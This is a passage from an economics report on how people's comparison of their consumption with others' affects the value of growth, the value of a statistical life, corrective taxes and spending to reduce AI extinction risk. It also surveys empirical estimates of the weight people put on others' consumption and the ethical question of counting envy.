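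Both pairs of economists regard a gain from destruction as an undesirable prediction, and the evidence supports treating it as a defect of the model. The prediction comes from an updating rule chosen to match asset prices, not from observations of how people's standards change after a brief loss. Campbell and Cochrane report that the alternatives leave the model's account of asset prices and consumption unchanged. With an ordinary linear habit, destroying output along a path of steady growth always lowers welfare. The monthly rule also has the strange implication that households with internal habits, who judge themselves against their own past, would deliberately make their consumption fluctuate.

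Campbell and Cochrane also note that adding a suitable function of average consumption to utility would make destruction harmful without changing the model's predictions. The model can therefore still be used as a theory of asset prices, but for the same reason, matching prices doesn't make it a guide to the value of growth.

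## What safety is worth when consumption is compared

People who overvalue consumption undervalue what they give up for it, including safety. Economists usually infer the value of safety from what individuals pay for their own protection, then apply that figure to laws and programmes that protect everyone at everyone's expense.

### From the private value of life to the planner's

Suppose a person has utility u if alive and zero if dead. A small cut p in the risk of death is worth p × u to them. Giving up a small amount m of consumption costs them m × u_c, where u_c is the marginal utility of their own consumption. They will pay up to the point where the two are equal, so the value of a statistical life, m/p, is

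private value = u / u_c.

If everyone pays m and everyone becomes safer, each person still gains p × u. But the benchmark falls along with consumption, so each dollar hurts only 1 − α times as much. This gives

planner's value = u / [(1 − α) × u_c],

with η in place of α in the ratio form. If the private value is $10 million, the planner's value is $12.5 million at a weight of 0.2 and $20 million at 0.5. The planner doesn't think that life matters more to people than they do, only that paying for safety costs them less when everyone pays.

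### Frank and Sunstein's proposal

The economist Robert Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument about American regulation in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001). Government agencies then valued a statistical life at about $4 million, and Frank and Sunstein argued for a figure between $4.7 million and $7 million.

They illustrate the problem with two workers who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Earning more than the other worker is worth another $100, and earning less is worth minus $100. The table shows what one worker gets, in dollars a week.

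| | Other worker takes the safe job | Other worker takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe job | 400 | 300 |
| Takes the risky job | 450 | 350 |

The risky job is better by $50 whatever the other worker does, so both take it and get $350 when they could have had $400. An economist who observed their choices would conclude that they valued safety at less than $50 a week.

To estimate the size of this error, Frank and Sunstein define the elasticity of position as the percentage by which a person's income must rise to make up for a 1 percent rise in the incomes of the people they compare themselves with. This elasticity is η in the ratio form, and also α in the difference form when everyone consumes the same amount. Survey answers about how much a family needs to get by have risen about as fast as average income, which suggests an elasticity of 1. Frank and Sunstein reject this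 as extreme, since it would make safety essentially free. They use an estimate of about one third from a Dutch study by van de Stadt, Kapteyn and van de Geer.

They then consider a worker who earns $50,000 and would pay $1,000 to cut his risk of death by 1 in 1,000. They calculate that he would pay about $333 more if everyone else paid too, which raises the value of life by 33 percent. The increase is only 17 percent if half the people he compares himself with are coworkers. His coworkers have the same safety and the same lower wages, so he doesn't fall behind them even in the market.

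These increases are too small for an elasticity of one third. When everyone pays $1,000, the lower benchmark makes up for a third of each person's loss, so each would pay $333 more. But when everyone pays the extra $333, the benchmark falls again and each would pay another $111, and so on. The total approaches $1,000/(1 − 1/3) = $1,500, an increase of 50 percent. The same reasoning turns the 17 percent into 25 percent. Applied to $4 million, the corrected increases give $5 million to $6 million, still within the range that Frank and Sunstein proposed.

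The calculation assumes that the people who become safer also pay for the added safety. Frank and Sunstein cite evidence that when American employers had to provide workers' compensation, wages fell by roughly the cost of the coverage, at least for nonunion workers. If shareholders or customers pay instead, the workers' benchmark may hardly change.

### Doubts about the evidence and about relative safety

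Kniesner and Viscusi (2002) replied in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* that relative economic position does not matter for evaluating regulations. One difficulty is that statistical models can't identify whom people compare themselves with, so researchers have to choose the group in advance, and a wrong choice can distort the estimated effect. The correction depends on this group and disappears if workers compare themselves only with coworkers.

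Some of Frank and Sunstein's evidence also suggests emulation, whereas the value of life needs correcting only if there is jealousy. They cite a study by Neumark and Postlewaite, which found that women whose sisters had no job were 16 to 25 percent more likely to work outside the home if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband.

Choices about safety could in principle reveal jealousy that ordinary purchases hide, because people weigh their whole utility, including any envy, when they decide what survival is worth. Suppose utility is logarithmic in the ratio form with η = 0.5, plus a constant that makes a year of life worth 4.5 times annual consumption, which is about what a $10 million value of life implies for an American with 40 years left to live. A person's private value of life becomes 2.31 times as large if only their own consumption doubles, and 2.15 times as large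 if everyone's does. Without comparison, the factor would be 2.31 in both cases. To detect jealousy of this size, researchers would therefore have to measure a 7 percent difference in the value of life, but the values that federal agencies had used by 2001 ranged from $1.5 million to $5.8 million.

Another reply is that the correction matters little in practice. According to *Economic Position Does Not Matter* (2002), nearly doubling the value of life would have almost no effect on whether a broad set of regulations was worthwhile. That is plausible if the benefits of most regulations are far above or far below their costs. But the correction could still matter for how much to spend, because the best amount can change even when some spending is clearly worthwhile.

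People may also compare safety itself. Frank and Sunstein accept that a danger may seem less objectionable where similar dangers are common. They expect this to matter less than comparison of incomes, because safety is hard to observe and keeps most of its value whatever others have. Let μ be the share of the benefit of safety that comes from being safer than others. A rule that protects everyone provides only the rest, so

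planner's value = private value × (1 − μ) / (1 − α).

With a private value of $10 million, α = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the planner's value is $15 million instead of $20 million. If μ equals α, the planner's value equals the private value.

This objection is weaker for extinction risk, because nobody can be safer from extinction than a neighbour. What people would give up to reduce that risk therefore includes no reward for being ahead, and μ drops out. But the figures in use come largely from wages in dangerous jobs, where one worker can be safer than another. If those wages include a payment for relative safety, they overstate what people would give up to reduce a shared risk, and the factor 1 − μ still applies.

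### What a tax on work leaves uncorrected

A tax on earnings at rate α makes people work and consume as much as the planner would choose, provided they don't compare their leisure with other people's. The tax doesn't correct what they spend on safety out of their take-home pay. Suppose a $100 smoke alarm cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A person with a private value of life of $10 million is just willing to buy it. At α = 0.5, the planner values it at $200. After the tax, the alarm still costs $100 of other consumption, and a person who buys it falls $100 behind the neighbours. A consumption tax that exempted safety equipment would correct this choice too.

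The same gap appears when the government buys the protection. *Status Effects, Public Goods Provision, and the Excess Burden* (Wendner and Goulder, 2008) models people who compare their consumption with others' but don't compare leisure. Everyone in the model benefits from a public good, which could be protection from a shared danger. With the corrective tax in place, the government should provide more of the good until one more unit costs as much as the total leisure people would give up for it.

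The answer changes if people measure the good's value in consumption. Under the corrective tax, each person values one more unit of their own consumption at 1/(1 − α) times the leisure it takes to produce. The amounts of consumption that people would each give up for the good, acting alone, therefore need to add up to only 1 − α of its cost. At α = 0.3, a $1 million programme is worthwhile once these amounts total $700,000, even though the government already taxes work at the corrective rate.

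Pay for dangerous work is an exception because the tax applies to it. With a 50 percent tax, a worker who accepts $1,000 less for a safer job loses only $500 of take-home pay. At α = 0.5, losing $500 of consumption alone hurts a person as much as losing $1,000 when everyone else loses $1,000 too. The tax therefore leads workers to choose the right amount of safety on the job, but they still buy too few smoke alarms.

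This affects how to interpret estimates from wages. Suppose differences in pre-tax wages imply a value of life of $10 million, and workers keep 70 percent of each extra dollar. They then give up $7 million of their own consumption per statistical life. If the weight on comparison, α, is 0.3, the planner's value is $7 million divided by 0.7, or $10 million, so the original estimate is correct. If α is lower, the estimate is too high. Raising such estimates, as Frank and Sunstein do, is justified only if α exceeds the tax rate.

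Comparison also makes public spending cheaper to finance. Taxes usually cost people more than the revenue they raise because they discourage work. Economists call the difference the excess burden. In one of Wendner and Goulder's calculations, at a 40 percent tax rate, an extra dollar of revenue has an excess burden of 14 cents without comparison, 8 cents at α = 0.2 and nothing at α = 0.4. When the tax rate is below the corrective rate, raising it does more good than harm. A government that can't use lump-sum taxes should then provide more of the public good than one that can.

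Wendner (2010), in *Ramsey, Pigou, and a Consumption Externality*, finds that this can happen even in a simple economy of identical people, where such a government would always provide less if people did not compare their consumption. Wendner (2011), in *Ramsey, Pigou, heterogenous agents, and non-atmospheric consumption externalities*, lets some people's consumption influence the benchmark more than other people's. If the most influential people respond least to the tax, the best tax rate tends to be lower.

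### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his estimate on a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

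In the model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and a representative person gives up a share s of income each year to reduce it. With Jones's assumptions, the best share satisfies

e^(ks) = k × m × W × (1 − s)².

Here k measures how effective spending is, m is the part of the risk that spending could remove, and W is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The left side rises with s because each further reduction in risk costs more. The right side falls because giving up another dollar hurts more as consumption shrinks (the curvature is 2).

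In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 percent without any spending and that at most half of it is removable, so m is 0.005. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which makes k about 6.9. A value of life of $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption. W is lower, at about 122, because people will have ten fewer years left when the risk arrives and discount the future by about 1 percent a year. The best share to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation includes only people alive today.

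Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the uncertain parameters varied widely, with the initial risk, for example, ranging from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mainly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the October 2025 slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called spending of $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify.

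The representative person in Jones's model doesn't compare their consumption with others', so the private and planner's values of life are the same. If people do compare, and $10 million is the private value, W should be divided by 1 − α. In the difference form with a current benchmark, the formula needs no other change, because the curvature for shared losses is still 2. The table shows the results with Jones's other baseline parameters.

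| α | Planner's value of life | Best share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 0.2 | $12.5 million | 18.2 percent | 0.64 percent |
| 0.5 | $20 million | 23.2 percent | 0.60 percent |

Doubling the value of life raises spending by a little less than half, because the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. In the ratio form with γ = 2 and η = 0.5, the curvature for shared losses is 1.5, and the best share is slightly higher, at 24.7 percent.

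Comparison matters more when it is unclear whether to spend anything. With the baseline parameters, spending is worthwhile if the initial risk exceeds 0.24 percent at α = 0 and 0.12 percent at α = 0.5. Jones also reports simulations with initial risks of up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent. Multiplying the risk by five has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the value of life by five, which corresponds to α = 0.8. The average share spent rises from 8.1 to 20.7 percent, and the proportion of simulations with no spending falls from 33 to 13 percent.

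All of these increases are smaller if the $10 million value of life was estimated from pre-tax wages. If workers keep 70 percent of each extra dollar, the planner's value of life is $8.75 million at α = 0.2 and $14 million at α = 0.5. The best shares are then 14.4 and 19.4 percent, compared with Jones's baseline of 15.8 percent. Other assumptions matter more. For example, if spending a year's GDP eliminated only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, Jones's recommended share would fall to 7.2 percent, even if people didn't compare their consumption with others'.

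## How strong comparisons are, and with whom

Most estimates that can be converted into a weight on other people's consumption lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Some come from studies of jealousy, in which researchers ask people to choose between imagined societies or measure how happy people are when their neighbours earn more. Others come from studies of emulation, which look at what people buy when those around them spend more. Converting these purchases into a value of α or η requires assuming a particular form of utility.

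### Choosing between societies

A choice between two societies can reveal jealousy because, unlike an ordinary purchase, it lets people choose what others have. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, gave 325 students at the University of Costa Rica such choices. The students had to pick the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content. This was meant to keep them from thinking about their own circumstances.

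In society A, the grandchild earns 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000 at the time) and the average is 360,000. In society B, the average is 240,000, and the grandchild's income falls over seven questions from 300,000 to 200,000. Prices and everything else are the same in both. The point at which a student switches from B to A shows how much income the student would give up to live among poorer people. If a student is indifferent, c / X^η must be equal in the two societies, which gives

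η = ln(c_A / c_B) / ln(X_A / X_B).

In the difference form, c − αX must be equal, which gives

α = (c_A − c_B) / (X_A − X_B).

Indifference at 245,000 colones, for example, implies that η is 0.5 and α is 0.46. Neither formula includes the curvature γ, because people prefer more of c / X^η to less whatever the value of γ. The method can therefore measure the weight on comparison without an estimate of γ, but for the same reason it can't show how the value of growth changes as people get richer.

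Alpizar and colleagues dropped the 13.5 percent of students whose answers were inconsistent and found a mean weight of 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form. Few students were close to the mean:

| Weight η implied by the answers | Share of students |
|---|---|
| below 0 | 22 percent |
| 0 to 0.125 | 22 percent |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 14 percent |
| 0.5 to 1 | 11 percent |
| 1 or more | 31 percent |

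The students in the first row chose society A even when the grandchild earned 300,000 in both, so they preferred other people to be richer. Those in the last row chose B even when the grandchild earned only 200,000 there, a third less than in A, though in both societies the grandchild earned five sixths of the average. In the ratio form, nobody with η below 1 would make this choice. Taken literally, the choice implies that these students would gain nothing from growth that everyone shared, or would even lose from it.

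Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students may have followed a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. This matters a great deal for the estimate because the students in the last row account for about 70 percent of the mean. Excluding them lowers the mean weight to 0.19, and also excluding the students in the first row raises it to 0.30.

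Students are not typical of the population, and their answers varied with background. Women, left-wing voters, and students of economics, law and social science cared more about relative income, while students with richer parents cared less. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) used a choice experiment with a random sample of Swedes and also found that relative income mattered a lot on average. These choices don't resolve Courty and Engineer's objection that people may envy better lives rather than larger purchases, because the societies differ only in income and people in the richer one presumably have better lives.

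### Happiness among richer neighbours

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, took reports of happiness from a national survey of American households and matched them with average earnings in each respondent's area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. To turn such a result into a weight, suppose that happiness depends on

b × (ln y − η ln Y),

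where y is a person's own income, Y is the neighbours' income and b is the strength of the effect of income. Dividing the harm from a 1 percent rise in Y by the benefit from a 1 percent rise in y gives η. Luttmer found the two effects to be of roughly the same size, which would put η near 1.

This estimate is probably too high. Income in a single year is a poor measure of a household's lasting standard of living, which makes the benefit of one's own income look smaller than it is. If the true benefit were twice the measured one, η would be 0.5. Areas with high earnings also tend to have high prices, so part of the apparent envy may be due to high rents. However, richer neighbours can also bring better schools and safer streets, which would bias the estimate downward. Luttmer found a stronger effect among people who socialised more with their neighbours. This is easier to explain by comparison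 than by prices, since everyone in an area pays those.

Stutzer (2004), in *The role of income aspirations in individual happiness*, measured the benchmark more directly by asking people how they evaluated different incomes. People with higher income aspirations were less satisfied with their lives, other things equal. Aspirations rose with both a person's own income and the average income in their community, which suggests that people form both internal and external habits.

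### What people buy when others spend more

A lottery is close to an ideal experiment on emulation because chance determines whose neighbours get richer. Every week the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, which covers 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who bought a ticket. Kuhn and colleagues explain that about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode receive the equivalent of eight months' income, while the other households receive nothing.

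Arrow and Dasgupta cited early work on this lottery as evidence that neighbours' consumption hardly changes, but later results are less clear-cut. In *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008), Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues found that neighbours did respond in two kinds of spending that are easy to see from the street, cars and exterior home renovations. The effect on neighbours' cars remained in the published version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011).

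Kuhn and colleagues also asked about happiness six months after the draw and found that winners were no happier and their neighbours no less happy. If the measure shows no effect of eight months' income on the people who receive it, it is not sensitive enough to detect the smaller effect on their neighbours, so the result does not establish emulation without jealousy.

People also react to their neighbours' losses. *Thy Neighbor's Misfortune* (2021), a study of card transactions in Singapore, found that people's monthly card spending fell by about 3.4 percent over the year after a neighbour in their building went bankrupt. But a bankruptcy may also frighten neighbours into saving, so comparison may not explain the whole drop.

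Most studies have no lottery and rely on ordinary variation in spending. Their main difficulty is that similar people tend to change their spending together even when they aren't copying one another. If teachers in one town all cut back in the same year, the cause may be imitation or a shared pay freeze. Maurer and Meier (2008), in *Smooth it Like the "Joneses?"*, examined this problem with American panel data. They grouped households by social and demographic characteristics and asked whether a household's spending grew faster when its peers' spending did.

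Maurer and Meier at first found a very strong link between households' spending and that of their peers. To separate real influence from shared circumstances, they used the fact that people who influence one another amplify a common change. Suppose a 1 percent rise in peers' spending leads a household to spend 0.3 percent more. An event that would by itself raise each household's spending by 1 percent then raises the whole group's by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43 percent. The gap between individual and group responses helps to identify real influence. After they allowed for shared circumstances, much of the link disappeared, though a moderate effect remained for several definitions of a peer group.

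De Giorgi, Frederiksen and Pistaferri (2020), in *Consumption Network Effects*, used Danish tax and employment records to get around the difficulty in another way. They defined a household's peers as the spouses' co-workers. Those co-workers' own spouses have colleagues whom the first household doesn't know. Changes at those distant workplaces can affect the first household's spending only through the co-workers in between. Their estimates again show that people's spending responds to their peers' spending.

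### The newest evidence on visible goods

Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova (2025), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality*, studied American spending from 1984 to 2018 on clothing, personal care, vehicles and food away from home, which together make up almost 22 percent of household spending. Each household's benchmark was the visible spending of others in the same broad region and age group (25 to 44 or 45 to 64).

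From 2010 to 2018, households spent more on visible goods when such spending varied more within their group, and they spent less on other goods and saved less. Ferrer and colleagues estimate that total household spending could have been up to 25 percent lower without these distortions. They found no comparable effect before the Great Recession, and suggest that low interest rates and social media may explain the change.

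If that explanation is right, the strength of comparison isn't a fixed feature of human nature, and estimates from one decade may not apply to another. The 25 percent figure, however, measures how far spending departs from what it would be without the externality, and isn't an estimate of α. It also comes largely from differences in inequality, and inequality measured this way wouldn't change if everyone's visible spending rose by the same percentage.

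### Why purchases alone don't give α or η

Let κ measure emulation as the percentage by which a household raises its spending when its peers spend 1 percent more, with the value of an extra dollar to the household held constant. Maurer and Meier estimate a coefficient of this kind. In the difference form, marginal utility is (c − αC)^(−γ). When peers spend 1 percent more, a person who starts from the average keeps marginal utility constant by raising c by α percent, so κ equals α.

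In the ratio form, marginal utility is c^(−γ) × C^(η(γ−1)), and keeping it constant requires

κ = η × (γ − 1) / γ.

The same observed response therefore implies very different weights.

| Response κ | α, difference form | η, ratio form, γ = 1.5 | η, ratio form, γ = 2 | η, ratio form, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

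With logarithmic utility in the ratio form, κ is zero for every η, so a positive response is evidence against that combination. It is not evidence against logarithmic utility in the difference form. Even the correct values of κ and γ would not determine the amount of jealousy, since some of it may not affect behaviour.

In *Consumption Peer Effects and Utility Needs in India*, Lewbel, Norris, Pendakur and Qu (2022) use household spending surveys to estimate the strength of comparisons. They assume a form of utility in which peers' spending raises the amount people feel they need, which works like the benchmark in the difference form. They find that each additional rupee spent by a household's peers hurts it as much as losing about 0.25 rupees of its own spending, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. The estimate excludes any effects of peers' spending that are unrelated to felt needs,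 such as annoyance or pleasure.

### Own past or other people's consumption

Household data, unlike national data, can separate internal from external habits, because a household's own past consumption differs from its neighbours' consumption. Ravina, whose work Maurer and Meier discuss, used the spending of credit card holders in California and treated people in the same area as a household's reference group. She estimated a weight of about 0.5 on a household's own past consumption and about 0.29 on others' consumption.

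Together these would imply a distortion larger than 0.29, because a buyer who foresees the effect on their own habit counts only about half of today's enjoyment as net gain. The harm to others is 0.28 to 0.29 of today's enjoyment, or about 55 percent of that net gain. If the weight on a person's own past were only 0.1, the same harm would be about 31 percent of the net gain.

Other household studies find both kinds of comparison but differ on which is stronger. In *Habits and Envy*, Drechsel-Grau and Schmid (2013) followed American households from 1999 to 2009. They measured habits by a household's previous consumption, and envy (which this report calls emulation) by its response to the spending of households it would see as richer. Both mattered, and envy may have mattered more. In *Envy and Habits*, Alvarez-Cuadrado, Casado and Labeaga also found both in a panel of Spanish households. But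 Maurer and Meier describe the household evidence for internal habits as mixed at best.

Asset prices suggest that people compare their consumption more with their own past than with other people's consumption. Chen and Ludvigson (2009), in *Land of Addicts?*, estimated the shape of the habit from American consumption and stock returns instead of assuming a formula for it. Like Grishchenko, they found that an internal habit described the data better than an external one. This result doesn't rule out jealousy, which need not show up in asset prices.

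Estimates of the weight people put on past consumption depend heavily on the data. In the largest collection of estimates, *Habit Formation in Consumption*, Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova (2017) gathered 597 from 81 studies. The average was 0.4, but it was 0.6 in studies of whole economies and 0.1 in studies of households. A gap of about 0.5 remained after they allowed for differences in method and data.

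External habits are only one possible explanation for this gap. A regression on a household's own past consumption can miss the influence of other people's, while national data include both. If that explained the whole gap, the weight on one's own past consumption would be 0.1 and the weight on others' past consumption about 0.5. But national consumption also moves slowly if people are slow to notice economic news, even when nobody has habits of either kind. Errors in household surveys, meanwhile, lower the household estimates. If a family forgets to report a large purchase one year, its spending seems to jump the next year, which hides any persistence. Dennis's weights of 0.82 and 0.83 come from national data, so the same doubts apply to them.

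### A range for the weight

The table collects the estimates that translate into a weight on other people's consumption, including the Dutch estimate that Frank and Sunstein used.

| Study | People | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpizar and colleagues | students in Costa Rica | imagined societies | η = 0.45, α = 0.40 |
| The same, without the highest group | students in Costa Rica | imagined societies | η = 0.19 |
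| Van de Stadt and colleagues | Dutch households | survey | η about 0.33 |
| Luttmer | American households | happiness | η near 1 |
| Lewbel and colleagues | Indian households | spending, with assumed form | α = 0.25 |
| Ravina | Californian card holders | spending, with assumed form | α = 0.29 |

A range of 0.2 to 0.5 covers all of these estimates except Luttmer's and, narrowly, the reduced Costa Rican figure. Within this range, a small gain from growth is worth 50 to 80 percent as much to everyone as the private valuation suggests. The range is a judgment rather than a statistical interval. The studies use different measures in different countries, and the two spending estimates would change with the form of utility. Values near zero are hard to reconcile with the survey answers, unless people misjudge what would make them content. A value near 1 would require taking the happiness data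 or the most extreme students' answers at face value.

### Whom people compare themselves with

Researchers have to guess the reference group, and a wrong guess usually makes comparison look weaker than it is. Suppose people compare themselves only with friends, with a weight of η = 0.4, and friends' spending rises by 0.5 percent when average spending in the region rises by 1 percent. A study using regional averages would find a weight of 0.2. But general growth raises friends' spending as much as everyone else's, so the relevant weight for valuing growth is 0.4.

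The same thing happens if people have several reference groups. Someone with a weight of 0.2 on neighbours and 0.2 on co-workers would show a weight of 0.2 in a study of either group, provided the two groups' spending is unrelated. If everyone became richer, both benchmarks would rise. Estimates based on a single narrow group may therefore understate how much comparison affects the value of general growth.

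If people compare themselves mainly with those who consume more, as Drechsel-Grau and Schmid assume, it matters who gets the growth. Gains that went mostly to the rich would raise the benchmark for many people whose own consumption had hardly changed. Equal percentage gains would raise the benchmark in line with their consumption, which is the case α and η describe.

### Which goods they compare

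Alpizar and colleagues repeated their experiment with goods that an employer provides. Mean weights in the ratio form were 0.55 for cars, 0.56 for housing, and 0.41 for both insurance and vacation. They also prove that the weight for income is an average of the weights for individual goods, where each good counts according to its share of an extra dollar spent. The income weight of 0.45 fits this, since it lies between the weights for visible and less visible goods.

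The weights for insurance and vacation seem too high. About half of the Costa Rican students gave answers implying a weight above 0.25 for vacation. When Solnick and Hemenway offered American students a choice with the same threshold, only 20 percent picked the option that gave them less vacation in total but more than others had. Alpizar and colleagues point out that every good is equally visible in a survey because respondents learn what others have. In real life, few people know how well their neighbours are insured.

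If people compared only visible goods, the overall weight would be lower. In the American data that Ferrer and colleagues use, 22 percent of spending goes on visible goods and about 29 percent on housing. If people spend an extra dollar in the same proportions, and visible goods have the weight that the students put on cars, the overall weight would be 0.12, or 0.28 if housing also counts as visible. Growth could raise or lower these figures, depending on what people buy as they get richer.

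The case for taxing work depends even more on how much people compare leisure. If the students' weights for income and vacation hold for consumption and leisure, the corrective tax on earnings is (0.45 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 7 percent. It would be 45 percent if nobody compared leisure. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* supports the higher figure, because the Swedes in that study cared much less about relative leisure than about relative income, and may not have cared about relative leisure at all. They also cared much less about relative car safety than about relative income. This supports Frank and Sunstein's view that people compare safety less, and weakens the objection that μ might cancel the correction to the value of life.

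### From small differences to very large growth

Average income in the Costa Rican experiment varied between 240,000 and 360,000 colones, a factor of 1.5. Lottery prizes and neighbours' bankruptcies are also modest changes compared with a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption. Applying the estimates to such growth requires assuming that the weight stays the same as society gets richer. In the earlier example of ln c − 0.5 ln(1 + C), the weight rises from 0.25 when everyone consumes 1 to about 0.45 when everyone consumes 10, and a study of the poorer society couldn't have revealed the increase.

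The form of the utility function adds to the uncertainty. Alpizar and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish experiment of the same type, in which the ratio form explained people's choices somewhat better than the difference form. They consider the evidence too thin to choose between the two, and report results for both. The weights are nearly the same, 0.45 and 0.40, over the small differences in the survey. But the two forms can give very different answers for a tenfold gain, especially since choices between societies contain no information about γ.

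Historical changes in income are larger, but their effects are harder to interpret. The economist Richard Easterlin and others found that a country's average happiness stayed roughly constant as its average income rose, and concluded that only relative income matters. An external habit with η near 1 would explain this finding, but so would an equally strong internal habit, which would leave market valuations correct. Critics whom Alpizar and colleagues cite suggest a third explanation, that people may rate their happiness against a norm that rises with income. Someone who calls themselves "very happy" in a rich country may then be happier than someone who says the same in a poor one.

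## Whether a planner should count envy

The planner's lower valuation of growth depends both on how strongly people compare their consumption with others' and on the moral premise that discomfort at what others have counts as a loss, just as hunger or tiredness does. Some economists and philosophers reject this premise, but rejecting it doesn't always restore the higher private valuation.

### The argument in steps

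The case for the lower valuation has four premises:

1. Part of what people get from their consumption depends on how much others consume.
2. When everyone's consumption grows, the benchmark grows too, so people don't get that part.
3. Growth is worth what it adds to people's utility.
4. Utility includes everything people care about, including what others consume.

The first two premises are claims of fact. The third is close to what Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, call welfarism, the view that a state of affairs is good to the extent that people fare well in it or get what they prefer. Someone can accept the third premise and still reject the fourth by holding that only welfare matters but some of the things people want deserve no weight.

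### The case for leaving envy out

The economist John Harsanyi took this position in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He thought society should satisfy people's preferences, and that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. But he made two exceptions. Where people are misinformed, careless or carried away by emotion, he replaced their actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned calmly. He also excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if people would still feel them after such reasoning.

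Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. He therefore excluded people's hostile preferences when judging what is good for society, but counted their other preferences in full.

Other arguments concern what is a person's own business. In an example that Sen and Williams discuss, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more for Ms B not to read it. His wish doesn't seem important, however strong it is, because what B reads is up to her. The economist James Mirrlees, who also wrote for the volume, proposed ignoring some effects of this kind when A could simply decide not to be unhappy. By the same reasoning, a planner might ignore a man's distress at his neighbour's car. But people who could stop minding at will would already have a selfish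 reason to do so.

A practical argument against counting envy, made by Weinzierl (2016) in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*, is also that nobody can trace all the effects of a policy. If societies that treated envy as legitimate ended up with less trust, a rule against accommodating envy could protect welfare even though no economic model includes the effect. Weinzierl also surveyed Americans about redistribution that would raise total welfare by reducing envy. About half rejected it, and the share grew when the question made the role of envy more obvious. This is a reason to be careful about basing policy on envy, but it doesn't show that envious people lose nothing when others get richer, so it doesn't change the planner's valuation of growth.

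### The case for counting it

Ignoring what people feel can lead a planner to choose something that everyone considers worse. In the earlier economy where utility is ln c − 0.5 ln C − n, everyone would be better off if they all worked and consumed half as much, but a planner who ignored the term −0.5 ln C would reject this change. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved more generally that any method of judging policy that gives weight to something other than welfare will sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. Weinzierl takes this result as his starting point.

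Harsanyi's reason for excluding envy is also weaker in this case than his reason for excluding sadism. A sadist wants to hurt a victim, whereas here each person accepts a limit on their own consumption in return for the same limit on everyone else's, and nobody ends up worse off.

The objection is stronger when incomes differ. *Cardinal Sins?* compares rich consumers to a factory that pollutes a river. If people mind only what richer people consume, nobody else's consumption harms the richest, so a planner who makes them pay for the harm they cause leaves them worse off. Someone who thinks of envy as a kind of pollution will find this fair. Harsanyi would presumably have objected that envious people are asking society to act on a grudge.

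The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Harsanyi, argued instead that social evaluation should ignore a concern for other people's welfare that doesn't affect one's own. A man's wish that his neighbour had less wouldn't count if it left him feeling no worse, but if the neighbour's new car made him miserable, his misery would count like any other loss of welfare. The happiness studies find that people are less satisfied when their neighbours earn more. Ng would count such losses, but Harsanyi would exclude any that came from envy.

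### Comparisons that aren't envy

Many goods are useful only relative to what others have. Robert Frank has often used the example of houses near good schools. A family that spends more on housing can get its children into a better school, but if every family spends more and the number of good schools stays the same, the children end up in the same schools they would have attended anyway. Similarly, a suit for a job interview has to look good next to the other candidates' suits. The parents and candidates lose when others spend more, even if they wish each other well.

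In related work on poverty, Amartya Sen argued that what people need to take part in the life of their society rises with the general standard of living. He drew on Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Having less than others can therefore stop people from doing ordinary things, even if they don't envy those who have more.

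Willingness to pay to limit other people's spending doesn't show whether the motive is envy. John Rawls defined envy as a readiness to deprive better-off people of their advantages even if it means giving something up oneself. But a parent who would pay to stop others from bidding up house prices would also give something up to keep others from spending, and the motive need not be envy. Weinzierl notes that his formula for envy could equally describe concerns about status that involve no envy. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023), in *Optimal Taxation and Social Preferences*, call status the natural interpretation of relative consumption but accept that there are others.

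People may also dislike inequality itself, even when it favours them. In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman adapt, people lose utility when others have either more or less than they do. Suppose everyone starts out equal, and each dollar by which a person is ahead of the rest causes them discomfort equivalent to losing 25 cents. An extra dollar is then worth 75 cents to someone who gets it alone, but a full dollar to each person if everyone gets one. For such people, the planner values growth more than individuals do privately.

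### One function, two readings

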